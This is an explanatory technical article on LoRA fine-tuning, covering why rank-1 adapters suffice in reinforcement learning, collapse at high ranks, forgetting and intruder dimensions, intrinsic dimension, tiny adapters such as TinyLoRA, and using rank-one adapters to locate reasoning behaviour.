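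Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results reports the same outcome for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Over 500 steps, a rank-1 adapter trained at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning matched its reward curve. Yin and colleagues used a single learning rate in their main comparison, which may explain why LoRA trailed full fine-tuning there.

Thinking Machines had expected rank 1 to be enough because a reward carries so little information:

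1. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each, which gives 320,000 solutions.
2. Each solution earns one reward, correct or incorrect, which carries at most one bit.
3. The whole run therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits.
4. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, or nearly ten for every bit.

In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the example reply supplies information, so a thousand-token reply can supply about a thousand times as much as one reward in reinforcement learning.

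The weight update shows why a reward's length-independent limit holds. For one solution, the update is

*G* = *S* × *Adv*

*S* is the gradient of the log-probability of the text the model wrote, and *Adv* is the advantage. Given the training so far, *S* doesn't depend on the reward function, so only *Adv* can carry information about it. The information in *G* about the reward function therefore can't exceed the entropy of *Adv*, a measure of how unpredictable *Adv* is.

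One bit per solution is the maximum, reached when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, a reward carries only 0.47 bits, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing. The argument applies only to policy-gradient methods like this one. An algorithm that trained the model to predict its environment could learn much more from each attempt.

Reinforcement learning can also make an adapter store details that are unrelated to the reward, because *S* depends on the text of each solution. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured this on addition problems. At the same accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. Supervised fine-tuning stored more, as expected, but only about three times as much. A thousandfold difference would be surprising because the answers to additions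 are short.

A rank-1 adapter with enough storage may still be unable to produce the right behaviour, or training may fail to find the change that does. To test whether a small change can produce the behaviour, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained an adapter to copy the token probabilities of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. It used solutions to only 100 problems and concluded that the change was low-dimensional. The successful rank-1 runs are still the strongest evidence, because they show that reinforcement learning can find such a change directly.

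### Failures at high rank

*Structure Over Scale*, by Allan Kazakov and Abdurrahman Javat, also found that rank 1 worked well but reported a collapse at high ranks. They trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, with eight solutions per problem.

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

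Limited capacity can't explain this, since the adapters with the most parameters failed. The run's roughly 43,000 rewards supplied at most 43,000 bits of information, while even the rank-1 adapter had 2.7 million parameters.

Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same base model. The two experiments had a lot in common, but several settings differed.

| | Thinking Machines | *Structure Over Scale* |
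|---|---|---|
| Problems | DeepMath | The 5,399 hardest in DeepMath |
| Maximum solution length | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| α | 32 | 32 |
| Learning rate | Best of several for each rank | 0.00001 for every rank |
| Schedule | Constant rate | Brief rise, then gradual decay |
| High ranks | Matched low ranks | Collapsed at 128 and above |

The untuned learning rate is an obvious possible cause, but it may not be the whole explanation. With the usual α/*r* scaling, the first updates are about the same size at every rank. In the supervised experiments by Thinking Machines, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. But if the chosen rate was close to the highest at which training was stable, even a small difference between ranks could matter. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse. They attribute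 the disagreement to the combination of learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of updates.

Larger batches made the problem worse. Rank 64 scored 73.1% with 64 solutions per update, 8.7% with 128 and 6.0% with 256. Training still made only one pass through the data, so larger batches also meant fewer updates. Rank 8 fell to 20.3% at the largest batch size, probably because it had too few updates. It was still improving when training ended, whereas rank 64 never began to improve. A second random seed gave nearly the same results for rank 64, and rank 256 failed at every batch size with both seeds.

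Kazakov and Javat also measured how evenly each update spread its strength over its singular directions. The rank-256 update had an effective rank of only 18, but the rank-64 update had an effective rank of 14 and worked, so concentration alone doesn't cause the collapse.

Llama 3.1 8B learned almost nothing from the same problems, and its best LoRA score was 2.7%. The information argument may explain this, since a model that almost never finds a correct answer gets almost no information from its rewards. On this evidence, low ranks are the safer choice for reinforcement learning, but the starting model must already be able to solve some of the problems.

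### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside the training data, which is called forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured it by averaging scores on three benchmarks of common sense and school science. After continued pretraining on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5 and the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4 and the rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9. After both kinds of training on mathematics, the fully fine-tuned and rank-256 models differed by less than one point.

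Some of the low-rank adapters' advantage on code comes from learning less, because a model that changes less tends to forget less. But in instruction tuning on code, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. For mathematics, by contrast, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still substantially reduced performance on the model's original tasks. Its remedy, LaLoRA, penalises changes that those tasks are sensitive to. This recovered about four percentage points of the lost performance, although a stronger penalty also made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well.

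### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, traced much of LoRA's forgetting to a specific change in the weights. They compared the singular vectors of each matrix before and after fine-tuning. Since all of these vectors have length one, the cosine of the angle between two of them is their dot product. A singular vector *y* of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

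max |cos(*y*, *x*ᵢ)| < ε

where the maximum is over all the singular vectors *x*ᵢ of the base matrix and ε is a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. In other words, *y* doesn't closely resemble any single direction that the base matrix had.

Suppose a 9-by-9 base matrix has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors, with singular values 1.0, 0.9 and so on down to 0.2. An adapter adds the rank-one matrix θ*uu*ᵀ, where every entry of *u* is 1/3. The table shows how the strongest singular vector changes as θ increases.

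| θ | Largest singular value | Largest cosine with a base vector | Intruder at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.99 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.65 | No |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 5 | 5.61 | 0.36 | Yes |

The weakest update tilts the matrix's leading direction only slightly, while the strongest update produces a new leading direction that combines all nine axes in roughly equal amounts.

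Shuttleworth and colleagues applied this test to the ten strongest singular vectors of every matrix. Their models included the Llama 2 7B models from Biderman and colleagues and RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that they trained on six classification tasks. LoRA produced intruders in Llama 2 at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. LoRA+, PiSSA and VeRA also produced intruders.

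Models with more intruders forgot more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97 in RoBERTa, across learning rates and stages of training, but only 0.59 in Llama 2. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

To test for causation, the researchers changed the strength of the strongest intruder in each matrix:

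*W*_new = *W*₀ + Δ*W* + (λ − 1) σ*uv*ᵀ

*W*₀ is the base matrix, Δ*W* is the change from fine-tuning, and σ*uv*ᵀ is the intruder's part of the fine-tuned matrix. Setting λ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting.

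As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened neighbouring singular vectors that came from the base model, and forgetting increased. This control is less convincing than it looks, because weakening vectors that the base model relied on would likely damage it anyway. A better comparison would have been to weaken other parts of the adapter's update by the same amount. Without that comparison, a smaller update could explain some of the benefit.

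### Predicting when intruders appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how strong an update must be to create an intruder in a particular matrix. They multiplied the trained update by a strength *s*, with *s* = 1 for the adapter as trained, and derived the critical value

*s*\* = θ̄ / ( (α/*r*) σ₁(*BA*) )

Here σ₁(*BA*) is the largest singular value of *BA*. The threshold θ̄ depends only on the base matrix. For a square matrix with *n* singular values σᵢ,

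1/θ̄ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *z* / (*z*² − σᵢ²)

where *z* is slightly larger than the largest σᵢ. If *s*\* is 2, the adapter would have to be twice as strong to create an intruder in that matrix. If *s*\* is 0.5, half its strength would be enough, so the trained adapter should already have created one.

The formula assumes that the update points in random directions relative to the base matrix's singular vectors. It also requires choosing *z*. In five of the base models, moving *z* from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value changed the typical threshold by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4.

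Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven base models. For each of 9,840 matrices, they varied the strength of the update and recorded the strength at which the first intruder appeared. The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82.2% of the matrices. A much simpler method, which uses each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices, does about as well at 83%, but it requires measuring the thresholds first.

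The formula is more useful for identifying which matrices are at risk. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranked the one with the intruder as more at risk 89% of the time on average. LoRA doesn't always create intruders. At rank 256, they appeared in none of the adapted matrices of OLMo 2, 8% to 17% of those in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and 91% of those in Mistral 7B.

Real adapters typically created intruders at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. Trained updates don't point in random directions, and an adapter has several strong directions, any of which may cross the threshold first. When Xie and Alanwar added both effects to the prediction, the median ratio of measured to predicted strength rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

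The same calculation explains why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders. In Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning spread the update over roughly 345 directions, and the strongest was less than a hundredth of the threshold. LoRA has to concentrate a comparable change in at most *r* directions.

Xie and Alanwar also made the comparison that was missing from the earlier study. They strengthened either the matrices above their thresholds or those below, adding the same total amount of change in each case. In Mistral, strengthening the matrices above the thresholds raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on ordinary text from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening those below raised it to 39. In Qwen and Llama, strengthening the matrices above was only about 1.5 times as harmful as strengthening those below, so intruders matter in all three models but explain much less of the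 damage in Qwen and Llama.

Halving the learning rate was simpler than targeting intruders and worked about as well. Limiting the strength of each matrix's update according to its threshold reduced the increase in Mistral's perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77, while retraining at half the learning rate reduced it to 1.12, with similar scores on mathematics. For Qwen, which had few intruders, halving the rate made little difference. The threshold is therefore mostly useful as a warning that an update is too strong for a particular model. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, also link forgetting to update size. In their simplified model of attention, forgetting begins once the update passes a critical size.

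### Whether equal scores mean equal models

Two models can score equally on the training task but behave differently elsewhere. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained LoRA models with α either fixed at 8 or set to twice the rank. Both settings gave equivalent task accuracy, but the models with α fixed at 8 had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. At high learning rates, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning.

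Differences can also build up when a developer trains a model on one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the model's weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate after the first task, but the LoRA model then lost accuracy on earlier tasks much faster, and each new adapter added more intruder dimensions. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids this accumulation.

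In a test by Kazakov and Javat, full fine-tuning scored about the same as a rank-16 adapter on the hard DeepMath problems, but only 1.35% on 60 AIME problems, against 9.95% for the adapter. The paper lists only one learning rate for mathematics. If full fine-tuning also used that rate, it was probably several times too high, which could explain the poor result. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each method and found similar AIME scores.

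Even on the training task, a single score can miss differences between the methods. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA models wrote more varied solutions to HumanEval problems than fully fine-tuned models did, closer to the base model's variety. Full fine-tuning scored higher than rank-256 LoRA when each model had fewer than 64 attempts per problem, but the two scored equally with more.

Thinking Machines showed that a well-tuned adapter can learn a task as well as full fine-tuning, but didn't measure forgetting or look for intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing between equally accurate models by counting intruders, which requires no test data. But the count was only moderately correlated with forgetting in Llama 2, so it is more reliable to test both models on tasks outside the training data.

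## Why so few trained parameters are enough

In reinforcement learning, training a rank-1 adapter with about 3 million parameters can work as well as training all 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B. The usual explanation is that the model gains most of the abilities it needs during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen them. The evidence comes from counting how many numbers must change for the model to learn a task and from examining the changes themselves.

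### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a training problem is the smallest number of adjustable values that can reach a good solution. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues illustrate this in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) with a toy model of 1,000 parameters. The first 100 parameters must sum to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on, until the last 100 sum to 10. The parameters can move in 990 independent directions without breaking any of these ten conditions, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) bases its general definition on the same subtraction.

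Nobody can calculate the set of solutions for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate the dimension by training with

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *Pz*

Here *θ*₀ contains the network's starting parameters, *z* is a short vector of *d* trainable numbers, and *P* is a random matrix that converts *z* into a change to every parameter. The procedure is:

1. Choose a small *d*, generate *P* at random and leave it fixed.
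2. Start *z* at zero and train only *z*.
3. Compare the result with a network trained in the ordinary way.
4. Repeat with larger values of *d* until the score reaches 90% of the ordinary network's.

Li and colleagues chose 90% because, when they required an equal score, tiny differences in accuracy changed the estimates a lot. The method tends to overestimate the true dimension because a random *P* can miss solutions that a better-chosen *P* of the same size would reach.

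| Task | Parameters in the network | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 199,210 | 750 |
| Memorising random labels for the digits | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Playing the video game Pong | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

Across 20 networks for recognising digits, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The extra parameters mostly added more ways to reach the same solution. When the labels were random, there was no pattern to learn, so the network had to memorise all 50,000 of them, which took 3.8 dimensions per label. A low intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the task and isn't a general property of large networks.

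### Intrinsic dimension after pretraining

Those networks started from random weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta's *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as *θ*₀. For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, an ordinary *P* with *d* = 1,000 would take 1.42 TB of memory. The paper instead used a structured random transformation, which a program can apply without storing the whole matrix. It also set aside one of the *d* numbers for each layer as a trainable scale, so that training could change some layers more than others.

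The table gives the estimated dimension for two tasks. MRPC is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it has about 3,700 training examples. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions and has about 363,000.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Without the layer scales, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 numbers for MRPC instead of 207.

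The 90% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds because it applies to raw accuracy. If full training scores 85% on a balanced yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5%. Guessing scores 50%, so the small vector needs only about 76% of full training's improvement over guessing.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured it every 10,000 updates. The dimension of six later tasks fell during pretraining, although it did not include them. Harder tasks had higher dimensions throughout. Larger pretrained models also tended to have lower dimensions, but these were existing models pretrained with different methods, so size may not be the only cause. In the digit networks, size made little difference to the dimension.

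A low dimension could help explain why a huge model can learn from a few thousand examples without merely memorising them. Aghajanyan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that is proportional to √(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of examples. The bound applies only to models trained through *z*, and they acknowledge that nobody has proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space.

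A low intrinsic dimension is also different from a low rank. *P* spreads each number in *z* over every weight matrix, and the resulting change to each matrix normally has full rank. LoRA limits the rank but usually trains far more numbers than *z* contains. Hu and colleagues took the idea of a low-rank update from the work on intrinsic dimension, but they had to test it separately.

### Accuracy by rank in GPT-3

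Hu and colleagues trained adapters of several ranks on GPT-3's attention matrices. The table shows their percentage accuracy on WikiSQL, which asks for a database query that answers a question, and MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Random variation was about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI.

| Task | Adapted matrices | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
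|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | Query | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| WikiSQL | Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| WikiSQL | All four | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI | Query | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| MultiNLI | Query and value | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| MultiNLI | All four | 91.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 |

Raising the rank above 1 barely helped when the adapter covered at least the query and value matrices. The choice of matrices mattered more. On WikiSQL, a rank-1 adapter on all four attention matrices beat a rank-64 adapter on the query matrix alone by four points, with a sixteenth of the parameters.

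The much smaller GPT-2 Medium needed a higher rank to turn restaurant data into sentences. Its validation loss fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16 and stayed there up to rank 512. Hu and colleagues chose some of the training settings at rank 4, so other ranks might do slightly better with settings tuned for them.

### Overlap between adapters

If one or two directions do most of the work, adapters trained separately should find the same ones. To test this, Hu and colleagues compared the *A* matrices of a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter:

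φ(*i*, *j*) = ‖ *U*ᵢᵀ *U*′ⱼ ‖² / min(*i*, *j*)

*U*ᵢ contains the *i* strongest input directions of the rank-8 matrix, and *U*′ⱼ contains the *j* strongest of the rank-64 matrix. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets. The result is 1 if the smaller set lies within the space spanned by the larger, and 0 if the sets are perpendicular.

For example, suppose the first adapter's strongest direction is (1, 0, 0) and the second adapter's two strongest are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The dot products are 0.8 and 0, so φ(1, 2) = 0.8² + 0² = 0.64.

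In layer 48 of GPT-3's 96, the strongest directions of the two adapters overlapped by more than 0.5. Two random directions in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions would overlap by 1/12,288 on average, so chance can't explain this. The weaker directions overlapped much less. Two rank-64 adapters trained with different random seeds also shared some directions, more for the query matrix than for the value matrix. That fits the accuracy table, where adapting the query matrix alone worked better at rank 4 than at rank 1.

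Hu and colleagues conclude that the shared directions are the useful ones and that the others may be mostly noise from training. Some of the noise may instead be left over from initialization, because *A* starts as random numbers and training may barely change some of its directions. The other directions could also be useful alternatives that only one of the runs found.

### The amplification factor

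The next question is how the update relates to the weights it modifies. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the base matrix already acted along the update's directions, and compared that with the size of the update:

amplification factor = ‖Δ*W*‖ / ‖*U*ᵀ*WV*‖

*U* and *V* now contain the output and input directions of the update Δ*W*, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose *W* has singular values of 10 and 0.5, and the update adds 5 to the smaller one. The update has size 5 in a direction where *W* has size 0.5, so the factor is 5/0.5 = 10.

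The table gives the measurements for the query matrix in layer 48, whose total size is 61.95.

| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Size of *W* along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Size of *W* along its own strongest directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Size of *W* along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Amplification factor | 21.6 | 1.9 |

At rank 4, the factor is 6.91/0.32, or about 21.6 (Hu and colleagues give 21.5). They infer that the update strengthens features the model learned in pretraining but didn't emphasise. At rank 64, the factor is only about 2, which they take as further evidence that most of the 64 directions are unnecessary.

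The update's directions are present in *W* but weak. *W* is 16 times as strong along them as along random directions, but only 1/68 as strong as along its own strongest directions. A high factor does not by itself show that the features already existed, because an update of the same size in random directions would also have a high factor, about 6.91/0.02, or 345.

Even so, any trained update is likely to overlap somewhat with *W*, because gradients are built from the inputs that reach a layer, and pretraining shaped *W* with similar inputs. The measurement also doesn't account for sign, so it can't distinguish an update that strengthens an existing connection from one that reverses it. The figures come from one matrix in one model, and Hu and colleagues did not test what the directions represented.

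### Frequency patterns in adapter updates

Singh (2026), in *SpectralLoRA*, applied the discrete cosine transform to rank-8 updates of the query and value matrices in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. JPEG compression uses this transform to rewrite an image as a sum of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. Across four language tasks, about 33% of the coefficients accounted for 90% of their total sum of squares. Keeping only the largest 10% lowered BERT's score by 1.95 points on sentiment classification and 7.2 on MultiNLI.

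Singh concludes that low frequencies dominate adapter updates, but he selected coefficients by size, regardless of frequency. Random matrices have a similar concentration. For a matrix of independent random numbers, the largest 44% or so of the coefficients hold 90% of the sum of squares, and for a random rank-one matrix the share needed is about 26%. A figure of 33% could therefore come from a few strong directions without any smooth pattern. The order of rows and columns in a weight matrix is also largely arbitrary, unlike the order of pixels in a photograph.

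The claimed tenfold saving in storage is wrong too. Each update has 589,824 entries, so a tenfold saving would mean storing about 59,000 numbers, but the two thin matrices contain only 12,288.

### Training 13 numbers

The smallest successful adapters so far come from reinforcement learning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, start from LoRA-XS, which trains a small square matrix between two frozen ones, and replace that matrix with a weighted sum of random matrices:

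*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ ( *v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + … ) *V*ᵀ

TinyLoRA takes *U*, Σ and *V* from the singular value decomposition of *W*, and the main experiments keep the two directions with the largest singular values. Each *P* is a fixed random 2-by-2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, which many weight matrices can share. TinyLoRA can therefore train as few as one number for the whole model, while a rank-1 LoRA-XS adapter needs at least one per weight matrix.

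Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks.

| Trained parameters | Average score | Share of full fine-tuning's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

The first and last scores come from an earlier study by another group, so differences in testing may affect the percentages. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a specialised version of the model, needed larger adapters. With 196 parameters it achieved only 29% of full fine-tuning's gain.

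The headline result, from a separate experiment on GSM8K's school math problems, is less certain. Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. But their results table lists 88.2% for the untrained model and 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, so the improvement may be about 3 points instead of 15.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at these sizes, scoring 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, against 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. This fits the argument that rewards supply far less information than example solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave less to learn. All their experiments used mathematics, so other subjects may need more parameters.

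### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Low-rank updates can work even if full fine-tuning makes high-rank ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning with no limit on the rank of the update. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Yet the changes to the weight matrices had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. They were spread thinly over almost every matrix rather than confined to a few directions.

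Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the changed weights was enough by repeating two training runs with every other weight frozen. The new models scored slightly higher than the originals, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 in one case and 72.2 against 69.8 in the other. More than 90% of their weights matched those of the originals. The method doesn't avoid full training, though, because a complete run is needed first to identify which weights change.

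Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight is rounded away. For example, adding 0.001 changes a stored weight of 0.01 but leaves a weight of 0.5 the same. The paper found that almost all weights have gradients, but reinforcement learning needs low learning rates to remain stable, so most changes are too small to survive rounding. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only 1.27% of the weights that changed in a single step at 32-bit precision also changed in the bfloat16 copy.

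Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also criticise Mukherjee and colleagues for counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less, because a bfloat16 weight near 0.001 can change by less than that. With a measure that adjusts for the size of each weight, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore still left more weights unchanged, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found the same contrast. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

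Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding isn't the whole explanation, because training programs keep 32-bit copies of the weights in which small changes can accumulate. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model largely determines where visible changes occur, and that reinforcement learning avoids the model's strongest directions.

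Whatever causes the sparsity, the released models run on the rounded weights, so changing a minority of weights is enough to produce their new behaviour. The nearly full rank is harder to interpret, because a very weak direction adds as much to the rank as a strong one, and rounding individual entries can itself raise the rank of a simple update. Xie and Alanwar used a measure that takes strength into account and found that a full fine-tuning update of Llama 3.1 8B was spread over roughly 345 directions, which is far below full rank but far above the ranks that work for LoRA.

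These results are compatible if a task has many solutions, as Li and colleagues' experiments suggest. Full fine-tuning can reach a solution that changes hundreds of directions, and an adapter can reach another that changes only a few.

### Bringing out abilities or adding them

The success of tiny adapters suggests that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already knows. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold only 208 bits, too few to store a body of new mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues propose that the knowledge is already in the weights and that training changes only the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in a base model, which fits this view.

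In Hu and colleagues' experiments with small datasets, GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MultiNLI with six examples in its prompt, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With a LoRA adapter, it scored 63.8% after training on 100 examples and 85.6% after 1,000. A thousand labels with three options carry at most 1,585 bits, so most of what the model needed to understand the sentences must have come from pretraining. Prompting alone had not brought out this ability, so a poor score before fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

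But training can also add new information. Random labels can't be stored in a network before it memorises them, and the earlier experiments with addition problems showed that adapters also store details of individual training examples. The tasks that worked at rank 1 needed little new information, but on 20 billion tokens of code even a rank-256 adapter did worse than full fine-tuning, possibly because it ran out of capacity.

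Hu and colleagues don't expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, if the task is in a language that the model did not see in pretraining, they think retraining the whole model could certainly do better, though they did not test this.

How much information a task adds is probably a better guide to the rank it needs than how difficult it looks. The amount of information can't fully settle whether an ability is new, because a small change could combine existing skills in a way the base model never would. This is especially hard to judge with reinforcement learning. It can reward only solutions that the model sometimes produces, but over many updates it could build on partial successes until the model solves problems that were originally out of reach. A high score from a small adapter doesn't rule out such a new ability, because the size of the change doesn't show what the base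 model could do.

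## Using very small adapters to locate a behaviour

If a tiny adapter is enough to give a model a new behaviour, a researcher can study the adapter instead of billions of changed weights. A rank-one adapter is the easiest kind of LoRA to study because each adapted matrix has only one input vector, one output vector and one activation per token.

### One number per token

At rank one, LoRA's two thin matrices shrink to vectors. With *a* for the input vector and *b* for the output vector, the adapted layer computes

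*h* = *Wx* + α (*a* · *x*) *b*

The dot product *a* · *x* is the adapter's activation for that token, and it sets how much of *b* the layer adds. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as conditional steering. The amount added depends on the input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. The table shows three inputs with α = 1, *a* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = (1, −1).

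| Input | Activation | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (2, −2) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | (−2, 2) |

The activation can be negative, so the same adapter can push the output in opposite directions on different tokens.

Activations are harder to interpret at higher ranks. A rank-two adapter with activations *s*₁ and *s*₂ adds *s*₁*b*₁ + *s*₂*b*₂. The same sum can be written as (*s*₁ + *s*₂)*b*₁ + *s*₂(*b*₂ − *b*₁), so an adapter with activations *s*₁ + *s*₂ and *s*₂ would behave identically. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* that this makes the individual activations of an ordinary higher-rank adapter unsuitable for interpretation. At rank one, the only way to change *a* and *b* without changing the adapter's behaviour is to multiply *a* by some number and divide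 *b* by it. That changes the activation's scale and perhaps its sign, but not which tokens it responds to. The activation may still respond to several unrelated things.

### A rank-one adapter for reasoning

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used this approach to study how an ordinary assistant becomes a reasoning model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for five epochs on 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The adapter had 448 components, one for each of the seven attention and MLP matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, and less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

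| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column gives the adapter's improvement as a share of the improvement from full fine-tuning. These shares are imprecise because the benchmarks are small. The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so one more correct answer would have raised the adapter's share from 73% to 82%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the adapter was two answers behind full fine-tuning. But the adapter raised scores substantially on all three benchmarks, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

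### What the activations respond to

To find out what each component responds to, Ward and colleagues recorded its activation on every token of the training set and collected the 64 passages with the strongest activations. GPT-5-mini labelled each component in at most ten words and rated how well the passages fitted the label. For comparison, the researchers did the same for 60 hidden units in each MLP block of the original model.

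GPT-5-mini rated 22% of the adapter's components as having a single clear meaning, about the same as for the hidden units. The components responded more often to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that mark steps in reasoning. One was active on "Wait", another on single-letter variables, and a third on the position numbers in chemical names. Ward and colleagues picked these examples because they were easy to interpret.

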